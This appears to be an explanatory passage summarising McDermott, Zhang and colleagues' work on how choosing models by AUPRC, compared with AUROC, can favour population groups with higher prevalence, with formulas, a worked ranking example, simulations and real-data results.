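McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that choosing models by AUPRC can also favor the group with more positives. They write both measures as averages over the scores t of positive cases:

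AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of people scoring above t].

The main difference between the formulas for AUROC and AUPRC is that AUPRC divides by the share of people who score above the threshold t. That share is small when t is high, so false positives with high scores count for more in AUPRC.

In the ten-case example, Model Y ranks a negative directly above a positive in two places. Correcting either mistake fixes one of the 25 positive-negative pairs, so AUROC rises by 0.04 in both cases. Correcting the higher-scoring mistake moves a positive from fifth place to fourth, which raises precision at that positive from 4/5 to 4/4. AUPRC averages precision over the five positives, so it rises by 0.04. Correcting the lower-scoring mistake moves a positive from seventh place to sixth, which raises precision from 5/7 to 5/6 and AUPRC by only 0.024.

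A group with higher prevalence usually has more people with high scores, so a developer who maximizes AUPRC will tend to improve the model for that group first. McDermott and colleagues proved that if scores are calibrated in the low-prevalence group, the probability that the single correction that most improves AUPRC involves only people in the higher-prevalence group approaches 1 as the low-prevalence group's prevalence approaches zero.

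They then simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. When they repeatedly corrected whichever ranking mistake would raise overall AUPRC the most, the ranking improved mainly in the 5% group. Doing the same for AUROC improved both groups about equally. In a more realistic version, they chose among random changes to the ranking, some of which made it worse. Choosing the changes that maximized AUPRC lowered the AUROC of the 1% group.

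Results on real data were less consistent. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four data sets, including COMPAS and intensive-care records, and compared groups by race and sex. Where prevalence differed strongly between groups, a high overall AUPRC was more closely associated than a high overall AUROC with an AUROC advantage for the higher-prevalence group. Where prevalence was similar, the results were mixed. The risk from using AUPRC is therefore greatest when a condition is much rarer in one group than in another. AUPRC can still suit a task in which false positives cause serious problems and fairness between groups is not a concern.
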